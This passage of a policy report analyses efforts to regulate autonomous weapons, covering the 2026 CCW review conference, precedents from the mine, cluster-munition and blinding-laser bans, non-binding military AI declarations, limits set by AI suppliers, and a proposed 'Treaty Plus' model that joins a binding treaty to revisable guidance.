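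Another change was to require only that a weapon's use and anticipated effects "can be understood", because the chairman thought it hard to ensure that people actually understand the weapon. An army could meet this standard by issuing a clear manual, even if nobody in the unit had read it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is stricter, because it depends on what a particular person understands. The draft also contains less on accountability. One paragraph was reduced to what the chairman called its essence, so as not to interfere in states' internal matters.

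Even so, Human Rights Watch judged the draft a sufficient foundation for negotiations. That seems right in terms of scope, since the draft covers most of the subjects a treaty would need. But it would be weak as a treaty, and France and Portugal, which both supported it, reminded the meeting that it was not a treaty.

### The case for a treaty, tested on earlier bans

Supporters argue that a treaty would give armies and manufacturers a clear rule, and that it would stigmatize the worst weapons, which would influence even states that hadn't joined. They also argue that it would place the same duties on every party, so that none would lose by being careful, and that it would be enforceable, unlike a voluntary declaration. Each of these claims can be tested against the conventions on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) and the protocol on blinding lasers (1995).

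The ICRC argues that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns and reduce their legal risks. The Convention on Cluster Munitions supports this argument because engineers can check a design against its rules. Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets over a wide area, and many fail to explode until a civilian finds them. The convention exempts a munition only if it contains fewer than ten submunitions and each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target object, and has electronic means of destroying and deactivating itself. The exemption also shows that governments have already written exact rules for munitions that find their own targets, and that they treated this ability as a reason for leniency. A treaty on autonomous weapons would give engineers similar clarity only if it contained comparable limits, because a requirement for "meaningful human control"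 alone would give them no clearer guidance than they have now.

There is good evidence that stigma works, but it seems to work far less well on governments that fear defeat than on those that can do without the weapon. The United States never joined the mine ban, yet it almost entirely stopped using anti-personnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War, and legal trade in them practically ceased. It did not join the cluster munitions ban either, but Textron, the last American manufacturer, ended production in 2016. After Russia invaded Ukraine, however, the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Ukraine accepted the mines although it was a party to the ban on them.

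The claim about equal duties has fared worst. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Convention. Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, the first state to do so. All five border Russia, which belongs to neither treaty, so the duties did not bind the neighbour they feared. Norway also borders Russia and stayed in, which suggests that the others were not forced to withdraw. The great majority of parties have stayed too. Still, the five governments gave up a rule they had followed for years, about a weapon that most generals regard as useful but replaceable. They would have more reason to leave a treaty on autonomous weapons if Russia remained outside it and fielded swarms.

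Enforcement of these treaties depends mainly on the parties. The Mine Ban Convention obliges each party to punish violations under its own criminal law, but it set up no court or permanent inspectorate. A party can leave with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice expires, it remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine, which could not leave for that reason, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, although the text does not provide for suspension. Other parties could protest but could not compel Ukraine to comply. A treaty is therefore more enforceable than a declaration chiefly because national courts can apply it and a government that breaks it has to defend its conduct on legal grounds.

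The protocol on blinding lasers is the most encouraging precedent. States adopted it by consensus under the CCW, the United States, Russia and China are all parties, and its ban has held for three decades. Its structure resembles the two-tier approach on a small scale. The first article bans laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision. The second requires armies to take feasible precautions, including training, against blinding people with lasers of any kind.

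The ban on blinding laser weapons has held partly because armies gave up so little. They kept their laser rangefinders and target designators, and the protocol does not cover blindness caused incidentally by legitimate use of such equipment. Soldiers also have many other ways to stop an enemy. The precedent therefore favours a ban on weapons that armies have little use for, such as those that nobody can direct or switch off. It offers less support for a ban on autonomous drones that hunt soldiers, because an army might value them highly if the enemy keeps jamming its radio links.

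### Verification and military value

An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, but the difference between a drone that needs an operator's approval to attack and one that does not may be a few lines of software, which a technician could change after the inspection. Hardware sometimes gives a clue, as the missing antennas did in Zaporizhzhia, but a drone with an antenna can also attack without using it. Trumbull also expects that governments could not easily prove that a given system complied with a treaty, because they keep the details of their weapons secret, and that a broad treaty might bring lawful weapons under suspicion too.

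The protocol banning blinding laser weapons has no inspections, so verification cannot be essential to every ban. The more a state could gain by cheating, the more verification matters. Secretly building blinding lasers would gain a state almost nothing, so its rivals did not need to check. But states would want proof that their rivals had not secretly removed the operators from their drones, because doing so might win battles.

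The more basic objection is therefore that autonomous weapons are militarily valuable. Trumbull argues that landmines had limited uses, whereas autonomous weapons can process data and react much faster than people, and that states are spending huge sums on them for this reason. This is a good reason to expect resistance to a general ban, but nobody in the mainstream of these talks proposes one. Speed matters most for defence against missiles, which the two-tier approach would permit. The advantage is less clear for a munition that roams a district for hours, since it would still be useful, though less convenient, with a limit on its area or duration.

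Rules on use are also somewhat easier to check than rules on design. A treaty could require armies to record the area, duration and target types that a commander set for each mission, and to keep those records for investigators. An army could falsify its records, but if a state had none, outsiders could at least establish that it had breached the treaty.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties to the CCW took up the expert group's report at their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. A United Nations transcript records the positions they had set out at the preparatory meeting in September. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol, warning that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues", and complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes to the expert group's text at the last minute. Russia wanted the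 group to continue as "a forum for discussions". Britain hoped for a new mandate that would command broad support and preserve the consensus, and China hoped for a mutually acceptable one, but neither committed itself to a treaty.

At the conference, the main advocates of a binding treaty were Brazil, Mexico and Panama, three European states (Austria, Belgium and Ireland), and New Zealand. They wanted states to negotiate it within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The United States and Russia kept to their earlier positions. Jurist reports that Russia also raised procedural objections and cited a 2024 working paper in which it had argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

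The conference overran by a night and ended just before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Accounts differ about who was mainly responsible for blocking the mandate. The Guardian's report emphasises Russia's objections. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss news report that singles out the United States among the opponents. Jurist names both. Under the consensus rule, either country could have blocked the mandate alone, so a change of policy in only one capital would not be enough to secure it in future.

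The parties adopted a mandate for the expert group "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. The group is to recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the parties will decide between them only after the drafting.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called this "a significant step forward". The campaign called it the lowest common denominator, and the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The wording gives some support to the Swiss view, because the previous mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" and the new one is to draft the instrument itself. Governments that lost provisions in September can also propose them again.

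The new mandate leaves every existing veto in place. The experts must agree by consensus on the text, and then on whether to recommend making it binding. The parties must agree again before they can adopt it. A government that does not want a treaty can take part in the drafting for two years, obtain concessions in return for its cooperation, and still refuse to make the result binding. Supporters can protect themselves only by withholding their own agreement.

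The CCW has adopted new law under the consensus rule, including the laser protocol in 1995 and stricter rules on mines in 1996. The Guardian's report says that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in the past thirty years. This is correct if one excludes the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, which mostly deals with clearing them up afterwards.

### How many states want a treaty

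Reports on the conference gave several figures for the support that a treaty enjoys. The figures count different things.

| Number of states | What they did | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | Voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | Whether they want a treaty |
| 130 | Expressed general support for a binding instrument at some time since monitoring began | What it should contain, and where to negotiate it |
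| 98 | Supported a binding instrument, or were open to one, by the middle of the November conference | Whether those merely open to a treaty would join it |
| 76 | Accepted the expert group's text as a basis for negotiations | Whether the result should be binding |

General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and a government can vote for one to show concern or to keep the discussion going. The 163 votes for the resolution therefore overstate support for a treaty. As the first two rows show, only 130 states have ever backed a binding instrument, so at least 33 of those that voted for the resolution have not. The vote does show that few states oppose any UN attention to the subject.

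The count of 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The title describes all of them as supporters, while Jurist describes them as "supporting or open to negotiating" a treaty, which is a looser test. If all 98 are parties to the CCW, they make up 77% of its 128 members, but the conference decides by consensus, so a single member can block the opening of negotiations.

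The two remaining figures come from Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring project. Its *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 76 states accepted the text as a basis for negotiations, and that 70 of them are CCW parties, or 55% of all parties. Some of the 76 have never explicitly supported a binding instrument. They also supported versions discussed between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, before the cuts of the final week. Support has nonetheless grown from 46 states at the end of 2025.

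Support is lower among the states that speak most often. At the March 2026 session, 26 countries spoke at least five times. Of these, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position. By the last morning of the September session, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken at least ten times. Many frequent speakers have advanced weapons industries, and a treaty would have most of its practical effect on states like these, although speaking often does not entitle them to a greater say. Counting every state equally is a better measure of a rule's legitimacy than of how many autonomous weapons it would affect.

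### Negotiating somewhere else

Supporters could avoid the veto by moving the negotiations out of the CCW. Russia, which benefits from the consensus rule, told the September meeting that discussing the subject in any other forum would be counterproductive. Britain, too, regards the CCW as uniquely suited to the task. States have used both of the main alternatives before.

| Route | How states decide | Precedents | Major military powers |
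|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | Consensus | Blinding lasers, 1995 | The United States, Russia and China all joined |
| General Assembly | Majority vote | Arms Trade Treaty, 2013; nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | China joined the first; the United States signed it but never ratified it; no nuclear-armed state joined the second |
| Outside the UN | Rules that the participants choose | Landmines, 1997; cluster munitions, 2008 | The United States, Russia, China and India joined neither |

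The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, is the most useful model for adopting a treaty through the General Assembly. States first tried to adopt it by consensus, but Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly a few days later and won the vote easily. They could do the same with the expert group's text if a few states refused to make it binding in 2028. The Assembly also includes states that are not parties to the CCW, and it could address police use of autonomous weapons and human rights in peacetime, which fall outside a convention on armed conflict.

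A conference outside the UN would give supporters the most control over the text. In 1996, after the CCW had tightened its rules on mines without banning them, Canada invited governments to negotiate a ban, and they finished within fourteen months. They worked quickly because governments that objected mostly stayed away or had no veto.

Under either route, the states with the most advanced weapons may not join. Trumbull compares a far-reaching treaty of this kind to the ban on nuclear weapons and expects it to have little practical effect on military powers for the foreseeable future. It might also end the discussions in Geneva and make the armies that stayed outside more secretive. But Trumbull admits that such a treaty would still hurt the United States. It could damage the country's reputation and complicate operations with allies that had joined, so Trumbull advises Washington to help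 write a treaty even if the United States never joins it.

How much the absence of the major powers matters depends on the rule. A ban on weapons that target people could do some good without them, as the mine ban did. The public could easily understand it, its parties could refuse to buy, make or host such weapons, and the stigma might discourage other states in peacetime. Detailed limits on the area, duration and targets of other autonomous weapons would achieve much less without the major powers. Few people would be disgusted by a munition that searched for radars for two hours instead of one, so these limits need the consent of the armies that would have to observe them. That consent is more likely in the CCW, at least if the United States changes its mind.

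The experience with cluster munitions suggests that supporters of a treaty do not have to choose between the forums immediately. After states that wanted a ban on those weapons concluded their own treaty in 2008, the United States and other military powers proposed a weaker protocol under the CCW that would have allowed many of them. About fifty states thought the protocol would undermine the ban, and in 2011 they blocked it using the consensus rule that usually protects the major powers. Governments that want binding rules on autonomous weapons can use the same rule to block a weak protocol in 2028, but they would then have no instrument at all unless they had already prepared their own treaty.

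## Non-binding rules and how they are kept up to date

Until governments agree on a treaty, any new international rules on human control will be non-binding. Governments and experts have already written several sets of such rules for military AI. These set a lower standard of human control than campaigners want, and none has a working procedure for keeping it up to date.

*International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* (Marchant, Allenby et al., 2011) discussed non-binding codes of conduct for lethal robots before the Geneva talks began. *Diplomats vs. Robots* (Rubner, 2020) explains that governments agree more readily to soft law because they can depart from it if circumstances change. They do not want to give up a military capability before they know what it is worth.

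### How rules without legal force change behaviour

No court can enforce a non-binding rule directly, so it has to work in other ways, such as through shared expectations. If fifty governments endorse a statement that soldiers must understand the limits of the AI they use, an army that doesn't teach its soldiers those limits has to explain why to its allies and its own parliament. Officers who want the training can also cite the statement in budget arguments.

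Peer pressure to follow non-binding rules works better when someone checks compliance. The ICRC's *New types of weapons need new forms of governance*, a 2018 blog post that does not represent the organisation's policy, gives the example of the Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments with no legal authority. The group sets standards against money laundering, its members evaluate one another's compliance, and it publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Foreign banks become wary of doing business in those countries, so a bad evaluation can cost a country money. The post describes it as far from certain that such techniques would work for weapons. This doubt is reasonable, because evaluators would need access to military secrets and banks would not punish an army for careless testing.

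Procurement is more promising because a defence ministry can act without waiting for other countries. If it writes a non-binding standard into a contract, the standard binds the supplier. For example, governments at a 2026 summit on military AI recommended making testing part of procurement and limiting each system to the uses for which it has passed tests. A ministry could apply this by refusing to pay for a munition until the manufacturer had tested it in every type of terrain where the army meant to use it. But the ministry could also waive the condition when in a hurry, and other governments would have no legal grounds to object.

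Soft law can also influence customary law, though slowly. A practice becomes customary law when states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it. Rubner points out that the ICRC consulted many soft-law sources for its study of customary humanitarian law. If most armies put time limits on loitering munitions and said the law required them, a time limit could become law without a treaty. A government can resist this by insisting that its practice is only policy, much as the United States refuses to treat human control as a legal standard.

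### What governments have endorsed

The eleven guiding principles of 2019 have the broadest support, because all the parties to the CCW, including the major military powers, accepted them. The main principle on the human role is that people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" (quoted in Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). Another principle lets the form and extent of human involvement vary with the context. None of the eleven requires meaningful human control, so a government that released the swarm with no recall link could claim to respect them all by naming the officer responsible.

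The United States launched its own text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, in February 2023. It covers all military AI, including software that only gives advice, and calls for a "responsible human chain of command and control". Under its ten measures, states should, for example, train personnel well enough to make "context-informed judgments" and to reduce automation bias. They should also have safeguards, such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. None of the measures requires a person to control a particular attack.

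By 1 November 2023, 32 states had endorsed the declaration, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). By the first plenary meeting in March 2024, 54 had endorsed it, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that China was not among the early endorsers. The process stopped after the change of American administration in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The endorsements have no expiry date, but nobody now convenes the endorsing states.

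The REAIM summits, which the Netherlands started, bring governments together with companies and researchers. Each summit has produced a new text. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) reports that 58 states endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague in February 2023 and 63 endorsed the Blueprint for Action in Seoul in September 2024.

Support fell at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the new text, *Pathways to Action*. Others joined later, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* lists 45. They include Britain, France, Pakistan, South Korea, Türkiye and Ukraine, so some of the supporters have advanced drones. But *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singaporean institute RSIS, notes that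 this was the first summit text that neither the United States nor China endorsed. Both had endorsed the first text, and the United States had also endorsed the second, but China had not. The organisers did not invite Russia.

China rejected the 2024 text mainly because of a passage on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security. China still did not sign the 2026 text, which has no such passage, so it must have had other objections. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* gives the view of an analyst named Jin, who cites the vagueness of "responsible use" and Chinese fears that the framework would entrench Western dominance of the technology.

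*Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026) recommends that decision-support software "support, not replace" human judgement, and that the degree of human involvement suit the context, the system, and human factors such as training and fatigue. The mention of fatigue improves on most official texts, which assume an alert operator. The document also recommends audit trails, incident reporting and digital forensics. An army that followed this advice would have the records that investigators lacked after the reported drone attack near Bakhmut. The document does not mention meaningful human control, although the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs had said that the 2024 Blueprint outlined principles to ensure it.

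*Responsible by Design* is a report by the Global Commission on REAIM, which the Dutch foreign ministry set up. The commission's eighteen members include Michael Horowitz, who ran the experiments on automation bias, and Jeroen van den Hoven, co-author of the tracking and tracing conditions. The report expresses only the members' views, and no state has endorsed it, though *Pathways to Action* takes note of it. The commissioners want engineers to design military AI so that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions" stays with human operators. They also warn that people may become "rubber stampers" when systems are fast and complex.

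| Text | Date | Support | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles | 2019 | CCW parties, by consensus | People stay responsible; their involvement varies with context |
| Political Declaration | 2023 | 54 states by March 2024; process suspended | Human chain of command and trained judgement |
| REAIM Call to Action | 2023 | 58 states, including the US and China | People stay responsible and accountable |
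| REAIM Blueprint for Action | 2024 | 63 states, including the US | Meaningful human control, in Spain's summary |
| *Responsible by Design* | 2025 | Eighteen commissioners, no states | Operators keep ultimate responsibility for critical decisions |
| REAIM *Pathways to Action* | 2026 | 45 states, without the US, China or Russia | Involvement appropriate to context, training and fatigue |

### The Montreux and Tallinn models

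Governments and lawyers have used soft law in other parts of the law of war, and two of their texts are useful models. One is the Montreux Document of 2008, which deals with private military companies. Switzerland and the ICRC led the work on it. Seventeen states, including the United States and China, supported it at first, and nearly sixty do now.

One part of the document restates the existing legal duties of the states that hire such companies, host their operations or have them on their territory. The other lists more than seventy good practices, such as vetting staff and making proper training a condition of the contract. This separation might have saved the paragraph that the expert group's chairman deleted in the dispute over "shall" and "should", because a text in two parts can use "must" for existing law and "should" for everything else.

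Government contracts gave the Montreux practices some force. Companies signed a related code of conduct in 2010, and an association that certifies them and handles complaints followed in 2013. The US State Department and the Swiss government then required certain contractors to join the association. This model works on companies whose customers want to be respectable. But Russia never endorsed the Montreux Document, and the Wagner Group, the Russian company that fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries, had no reason to care about certification.

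The Tallinn Manual sets out how existing international law applies to cyber operations. A group of experts led by the law professor Michael Schmitt wrote it at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. The first edition, in 2013, contained 95 rules. The second, in 2017, contained 154 and also covered peacetime, and work on a third began in 2021. The experts all had to agree on the wording of each rule, and the commentary records where they disagreed about its meaning. No state can veto the manual because it does not need any state's endorsement.

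Experts writing a similar manual on autonomous weapons could examine when an attack begins, or whether a commander may count the military advantage of several strikes together. The manual would be less useful on human control itself. According to Bruun and colleagues, Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC hold that humanitarian law implicitly requires human control and judgement, which the United States disputes. To describe the law accurately, the experts would have to record this disagreement, since a restatement cannot create a duty that governments have not accepted. Russia and China might also dismiss a manual commissioned by a NATO centre.

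### What makes soft law dynamic

Soft law does not update itself. A declaration may be easier to amend than a treaty, but it becomes just as outdated if nobody has the job of amending it. Dynamic soft law therefore needs a procedure with five parts:

- a scheduled review, so that revision does not depend on somebody calling for it;
- an expert body that follows the technology and drafts changes;
- reporting by states on what they have done to apply the rules;
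- version control, meaning numbered or dated editions that show what has changed and which one a state follows;
- a trigger, meaning an event that starts a revision before the scheduled date.

Suppose a code of practice recommends that armies retest a weapon after every software update. A manufacturer then sells a munition that learns during its mission, so it has no separate updates to prompt a new test. If such a sale were a trigger for revising the code, the expert body would have to propose a new rule within, say, six months. Governments would adopt it as a new edition of the code and report whether they followed it. Without that trigger, the code would keep the old rule, which would not cover the new weapon.

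The Financial Action Task Force shows that non-binding rules can be kept up to date. It issued its first recommendations in 1990 and has revised them repeatedly. In 2018 it extended them to cryptocurrencies, which were little known when it adopted the previous full revision in 2012. It has a permanent secretariat and uses evaluations to find where a standard is failing.

None of the texts on military AI has all five parts, and neither do the Montreux Document and the Tallinn Manual.

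| Text | Scheduled review | Expert body | Reporting | Version control | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles | No | The expert group, now drafting another text | No | No | No |
| Political Declaration | Yearly meetings planned, then suspended | Working groups, now inactive | Promised, but details left to each state | No | No |
| REAIM texts | Summits at irregular intervals | The Global Commission, for two years | Voluntary | No, a new text each time | No |
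| *Responsible by Design* | No | Proposes a permanent network | No | No | No |
| Montreux Document | Regular forum, but the text has not changed | No | Voluntary | No | No |
| Tallinn Manual | No | Yes, for each edition | No | Yes | No |

The Political Declaration came closest, on paper, to having a way to keep its rules up to date. Its endorsers promised to publish "appropriate information" about how they applied the measures, and to refine them or add others. Breaking Defense described an American plan for yearly conferences, with smaller groups holding workshops and wargames in between and reporting back. The plan failed because it depended on Washington, which lost interest, and no other endorser took over.

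REAIM has survived the loss of American support because its host changes. Kenya will host a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027, although some observers thought the 2026 summit might be the last, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). REAIM's weakness is that each summit starts a new document and a new list of endorsers, so at least 18 of the 63 states that endorsed the 2024 text have not endorsed the 2026 one. It is unclear whether they reject the newer text, still follow the older one or have not got round to signing. If REAIM issued numbered editions of a single document, a government would have to say which edition it applied.

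To address some of these problems, the Global Commission recommended a permanent dialogue, starting with a yearly REAIM meeting, and a central network of experts. According to RSIS, the states in A Coruña adopted neither, probably because new bodies cost money. These two recommendations would have done the most to keep the states' text up to date.

The United Nations might permanently host the work of updating these rules. In June 2026 its members held their first exchange on military AI under UN auspices (Klare 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). Most participating states wanted a new UN process, and many favoured a working group open to every country, according to Just Security. The UN's disarmament research institute also launched a centre on AI, peace and security, which could do some of the work of an expert body. The United States did not attend. Russia did, but insisted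 that any such dialogue proceed by consensus, which would let a single state block any revision.

Regular revision can weaken non-binding rules. The term "context-appropriate" and the limit to military objects were both removed from the expert group's rolling text. Because the versions were dated, anyone who compared them could see when each was removed, but this did not prevent the removals. How well a revision procedure protects the rules depends on the governments that control it, unless something stops them from going below an agreed minimum.

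### Whether legal form decides compliance

Rubner argues that compliance in arms control does not seem to depend on legal form, since states have broken treaties while soft law has had good effects. There are historical examples of both. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and ran an enormous secret programme to make them. In 1991, the American and Soviet presidents each promised to withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or any inspections. The United States largely kept its promise. As far as outsiders could tell, Russia largely did too, although American officials later accused it of keeping some weapons it had pledged to eliminate.

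Many arms control treaties also lack oversight. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, examines 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and finds that nearly 40% have no oversight. Some of the others allow independent inspectors, some require states to report on themselves, and some only provide for consultation. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

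These figures describe oversight rather than compliance, so they cannot show that soft law works as well as a treaty. They do weaken the argument that a treaty on autonomous weapons would be better because it would bring inspections. Wan and colleagues add that the norm against cluster munitions has damaged the reputations of countries that use them, including those that never joined the ban. They do not measure this damage, and both Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons.

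Simply comparing compliance rates for treaties and voluntary texts would mislead, because governments tend to put modest requests in voluntary texts and reserve treaties for duties that they expect others to be tempted to break. An army can easily comply with a declaration that asks it to "consider" risk assessments, whereas a ban on a useful weapon will always produce some violations. A fair test would compare the same demand in both forms, on similar states, and nobody has done this for military AI. The evidence suggests that states can break binding rules and follow voluntary ones, but it does not show that a rule's form makes no difference.

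The difference between binding and non-binding rules is clearest when a government changes its mind. The five states that left the Mine Ban Convention had to give notice first, and their parliaments debated the decision. The American administration stopped the Political Declaration process without having to do either. Governments are willing to endorse a voluntary text because it leaves them free to change course, but this also means a new government can drop it without legal consequences.

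In *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, Pearson asks whether non-binding agreements have any practical effect when the most powerful countries ignore them. They probably have little effect on those countries, but they can still change what the countries that endorse them buy, how they train their soldiers and what they demand of their allies. The 45 states that endorsed *Pathways to Action* include several arms producers and countries with large armies.

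### Postponing a treaty or preparing for one

The main criticism of soft law is that it lets governments look active while they avoid binding commitments. In 2020 Germany's Green and Left parties criticised their government on these grounds for pursuing a soft-law agreement in Geneva. They wanted a binding ban, if necessary outside the CCW and without the main military powers, and hoped others would gradually join. Rubner replies that states would be more likely to accept soft law, which could set ground rules early and lead to a treaty if one proved necessary.

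His reply has a good precedent. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency issued voluntary guidelines on telling other countries about nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments used them as the basis for a binding convention, which they adopted that September. They could work so fast because much of the drafting was already done, though it took a catastrophe to make them act.

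American conduct since 2025 supports the critics. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026) reports that the United States again backed voluntary guidelines at the November 2026 conference. By then it had suspended its own voluntary declaration, voted against a UN resolution that only arranged an exchange of views on military AI, and declined to endorse the text from A Coruña. A government that wanted voluntary rules as a serious alternative to a treaty would have supported at least one of these. For now, the United States gives up nothing by offering guidelines, though another administration could change the policy.

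The reply is stronger for governments that want a treaty, because they can use soft law to try out its contents. The guiding principles are too general for this. The recommendations on audit trails and incident reporting are more useful, because if some armies adopt them, negotiators will learn what a drone can record and how much of the recording survives. In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Hiebert urges the middle powers that signed *Pathways to Action* to write a code of conduct now and preserve it until the military powers see its value. A voluntary code delays a treaty only if the code's supporters stop asking for a treaty, and most of the states that endorsed these texts could support both.

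### Limits set by AI companies

Companies that sell AI to armed forces can write private rules into their contracts and terms of use. These rules bind the customer under contract law, but other states have no say in them, and the company can change them.

In early 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was part of the Pentagon's Maven system. According to Hiebert, the company refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance, or for fully autonomous lethal weapons at least until it could ensure that they would not misfire on civilians or friendly soldiers. Just Security reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy, published in January, allowed no restriction beyond "any lawful use". On 27 February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred it from doing business with military contractors, and allowed six months to remove its models from defence systems. Hours later,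 American forces reportedly used Claude in their operations in Iran.

The Pentagon signed a replacement deal with Anthropic's rival OpenAI the same day. OpenAI's head of national security said the deal confines OpenAI's models to the cloud, so nobody can build them directly into weapons. That restriction would keep a model out of a drone that has to work without a radio link, but it would not prevent software on a distant server from proposing targets. Elon Musk's company xAI has also begun supplying its model to the military.

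Hiebert wrote soon afterwards that legal experts expected the government's case against Anthropic to fail in court, but that the Pentagon had moved on. A court victory would lift the penalty, but it would not oblige the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic or accept its terms. A supplier's limits therefore hold only while the customer cannot easily replace it, and the Pentagon found another supplier within a day.

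## The Treaty Plus approach: a treaty joined to evolving soft law

Treaty Plus would put the core duties of human control into a binding treaty and the methods for meeting them into guidance that states regularly revise. Supporters want a binding treaty because governments or suppliers can abandon voluntary rules whenever they choose, and they want revisable guidance because a treaty's wording can stay the same for decades after the weapons have changed. Several researchers have argued for parts of this design under other names.

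### Earlier proposals for combining hard and soft law

The legal researcher Vanessa Vohs, in *Seeking the Holy Grail?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2022), criticised diplomats for treating the form of the rules as all or nothing. At the end of the 2021 talks in Geneva, Russia would accept only non-binding language, and Cuba only a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Vohs thought a protocol was unlikely soon, because all the CCW's protocols except the one on blinding lasers had followed atrocities that outraged the public. The article recommended a code of conduct like the Montreux Document, an expert manual like the Tallinn Manual, and talks outside the United Nations to put pressure on the Geneva group.

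Vohs wanted soft law to "foster a common understanding and push for future hard law". The treaty is a later goal in that proposal, whereas it is one of the two parts of Treaty Plus. Vohs also quotes the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a research group funded by the German Foreign Office, which doubted that a single treaty could deal with every aspect of these weapons. One reason is that the CCW covers only armed conflict, so a protocol to it would not regulate police use. This is a good reason to have several instruments, but not to make some of them non-binding, since a second treaty could cover the police.

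iPRAW's understanding of human control provides a better argument for dividing the work between a treaty and soft law. *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler, 2022), a paper for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), explains that this understanding requires people to understand the situation and have options to intervene during an attack. How much control this means depends on the setting. States could oblige a person to monitor a weapon used in a city and intervene if necessary, while intervention would matter less for an autonomous submarine. A treaty could contain the general requirement, and guidance could explain how it applies in each setting.

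Other mixed proposals differ in how much they would make binding. Chang (2025), in *Taming the Terminator*, considers a comprehensive treaty unlikely in the short term and would prohibit only the riskiest uses, such as letting AI control nuclear weapons. National law and non-binding technical standards would cover the rest. A briefing from GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, goes further. It calls for binding prohibitions on all unpredictable autonomous weapons, and for technical standards on human control and on how well a system can explain its decisions. Treaty Plus is closer to GIGA's proposal because its binding part would apply to every autonomous weapon.

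### Testing the premises

The argument for Treaty Plus has four premises:

1. The core principles of human control are stable.
2. The technical detail changes fast.
3. Treaties are slow to amend.
4. Soft law alone lacks authority.

If all four are true, it makes sense to put the principles in a treaty and the detail in soft law.

The history of humanitarian law supports the first premise. The treaty rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution have kept the same wording since 1977, through the arrival of armed drones and cyberattacks. Sauer writes in *Stepping back from the brink* that people who discuss a new treaty commonly expect it to establish a duty to retain meaningful human control over the use of force, rather than to prohibit a category of weapons. Such a duty does not depend on a particular technology, though some versions of it would become outdated as technology improves.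 If software became much better than people at recognising civilians, a rule that a person must approve every strike might lead to more deaths, but a rule that a person must limit each attack and answer for it would still make sense.

However, governments can still disagree about a stable principle. Within nine months, the expert group dropped "context-appropriate" from its main sentence on control and then reversed the order of "human judgement and control", though no new weapon prompted either change. Treaty Plus would help with such disagreement only if governments found a general duty easier to accept once the detail was in a separate text.

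The second premise is true of drones. In May 2025 Russia began serial production of a drone that follows a target its operator has picked. Fourteen months later, investigators in Zaporizhzhia were examining drones with no antenna for an operator to use. Guidance on how operators should monitor their video links would not have covered those drones.

Some technical rules last much longer. The binding technical annex to the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines sets limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. These limits have lasted thirty years because they restrict the result and let engineers choose the mechanism.

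The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons has held up less well. It covers weapons "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people, so a government can argue that a shell designed mainly to make smoke is exempt, even if it also burns people. In *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (Lieber Institute, 2026), the lawyer Natalie Nunn concludes that rules should depend on what a weapon may do, not what it is called.

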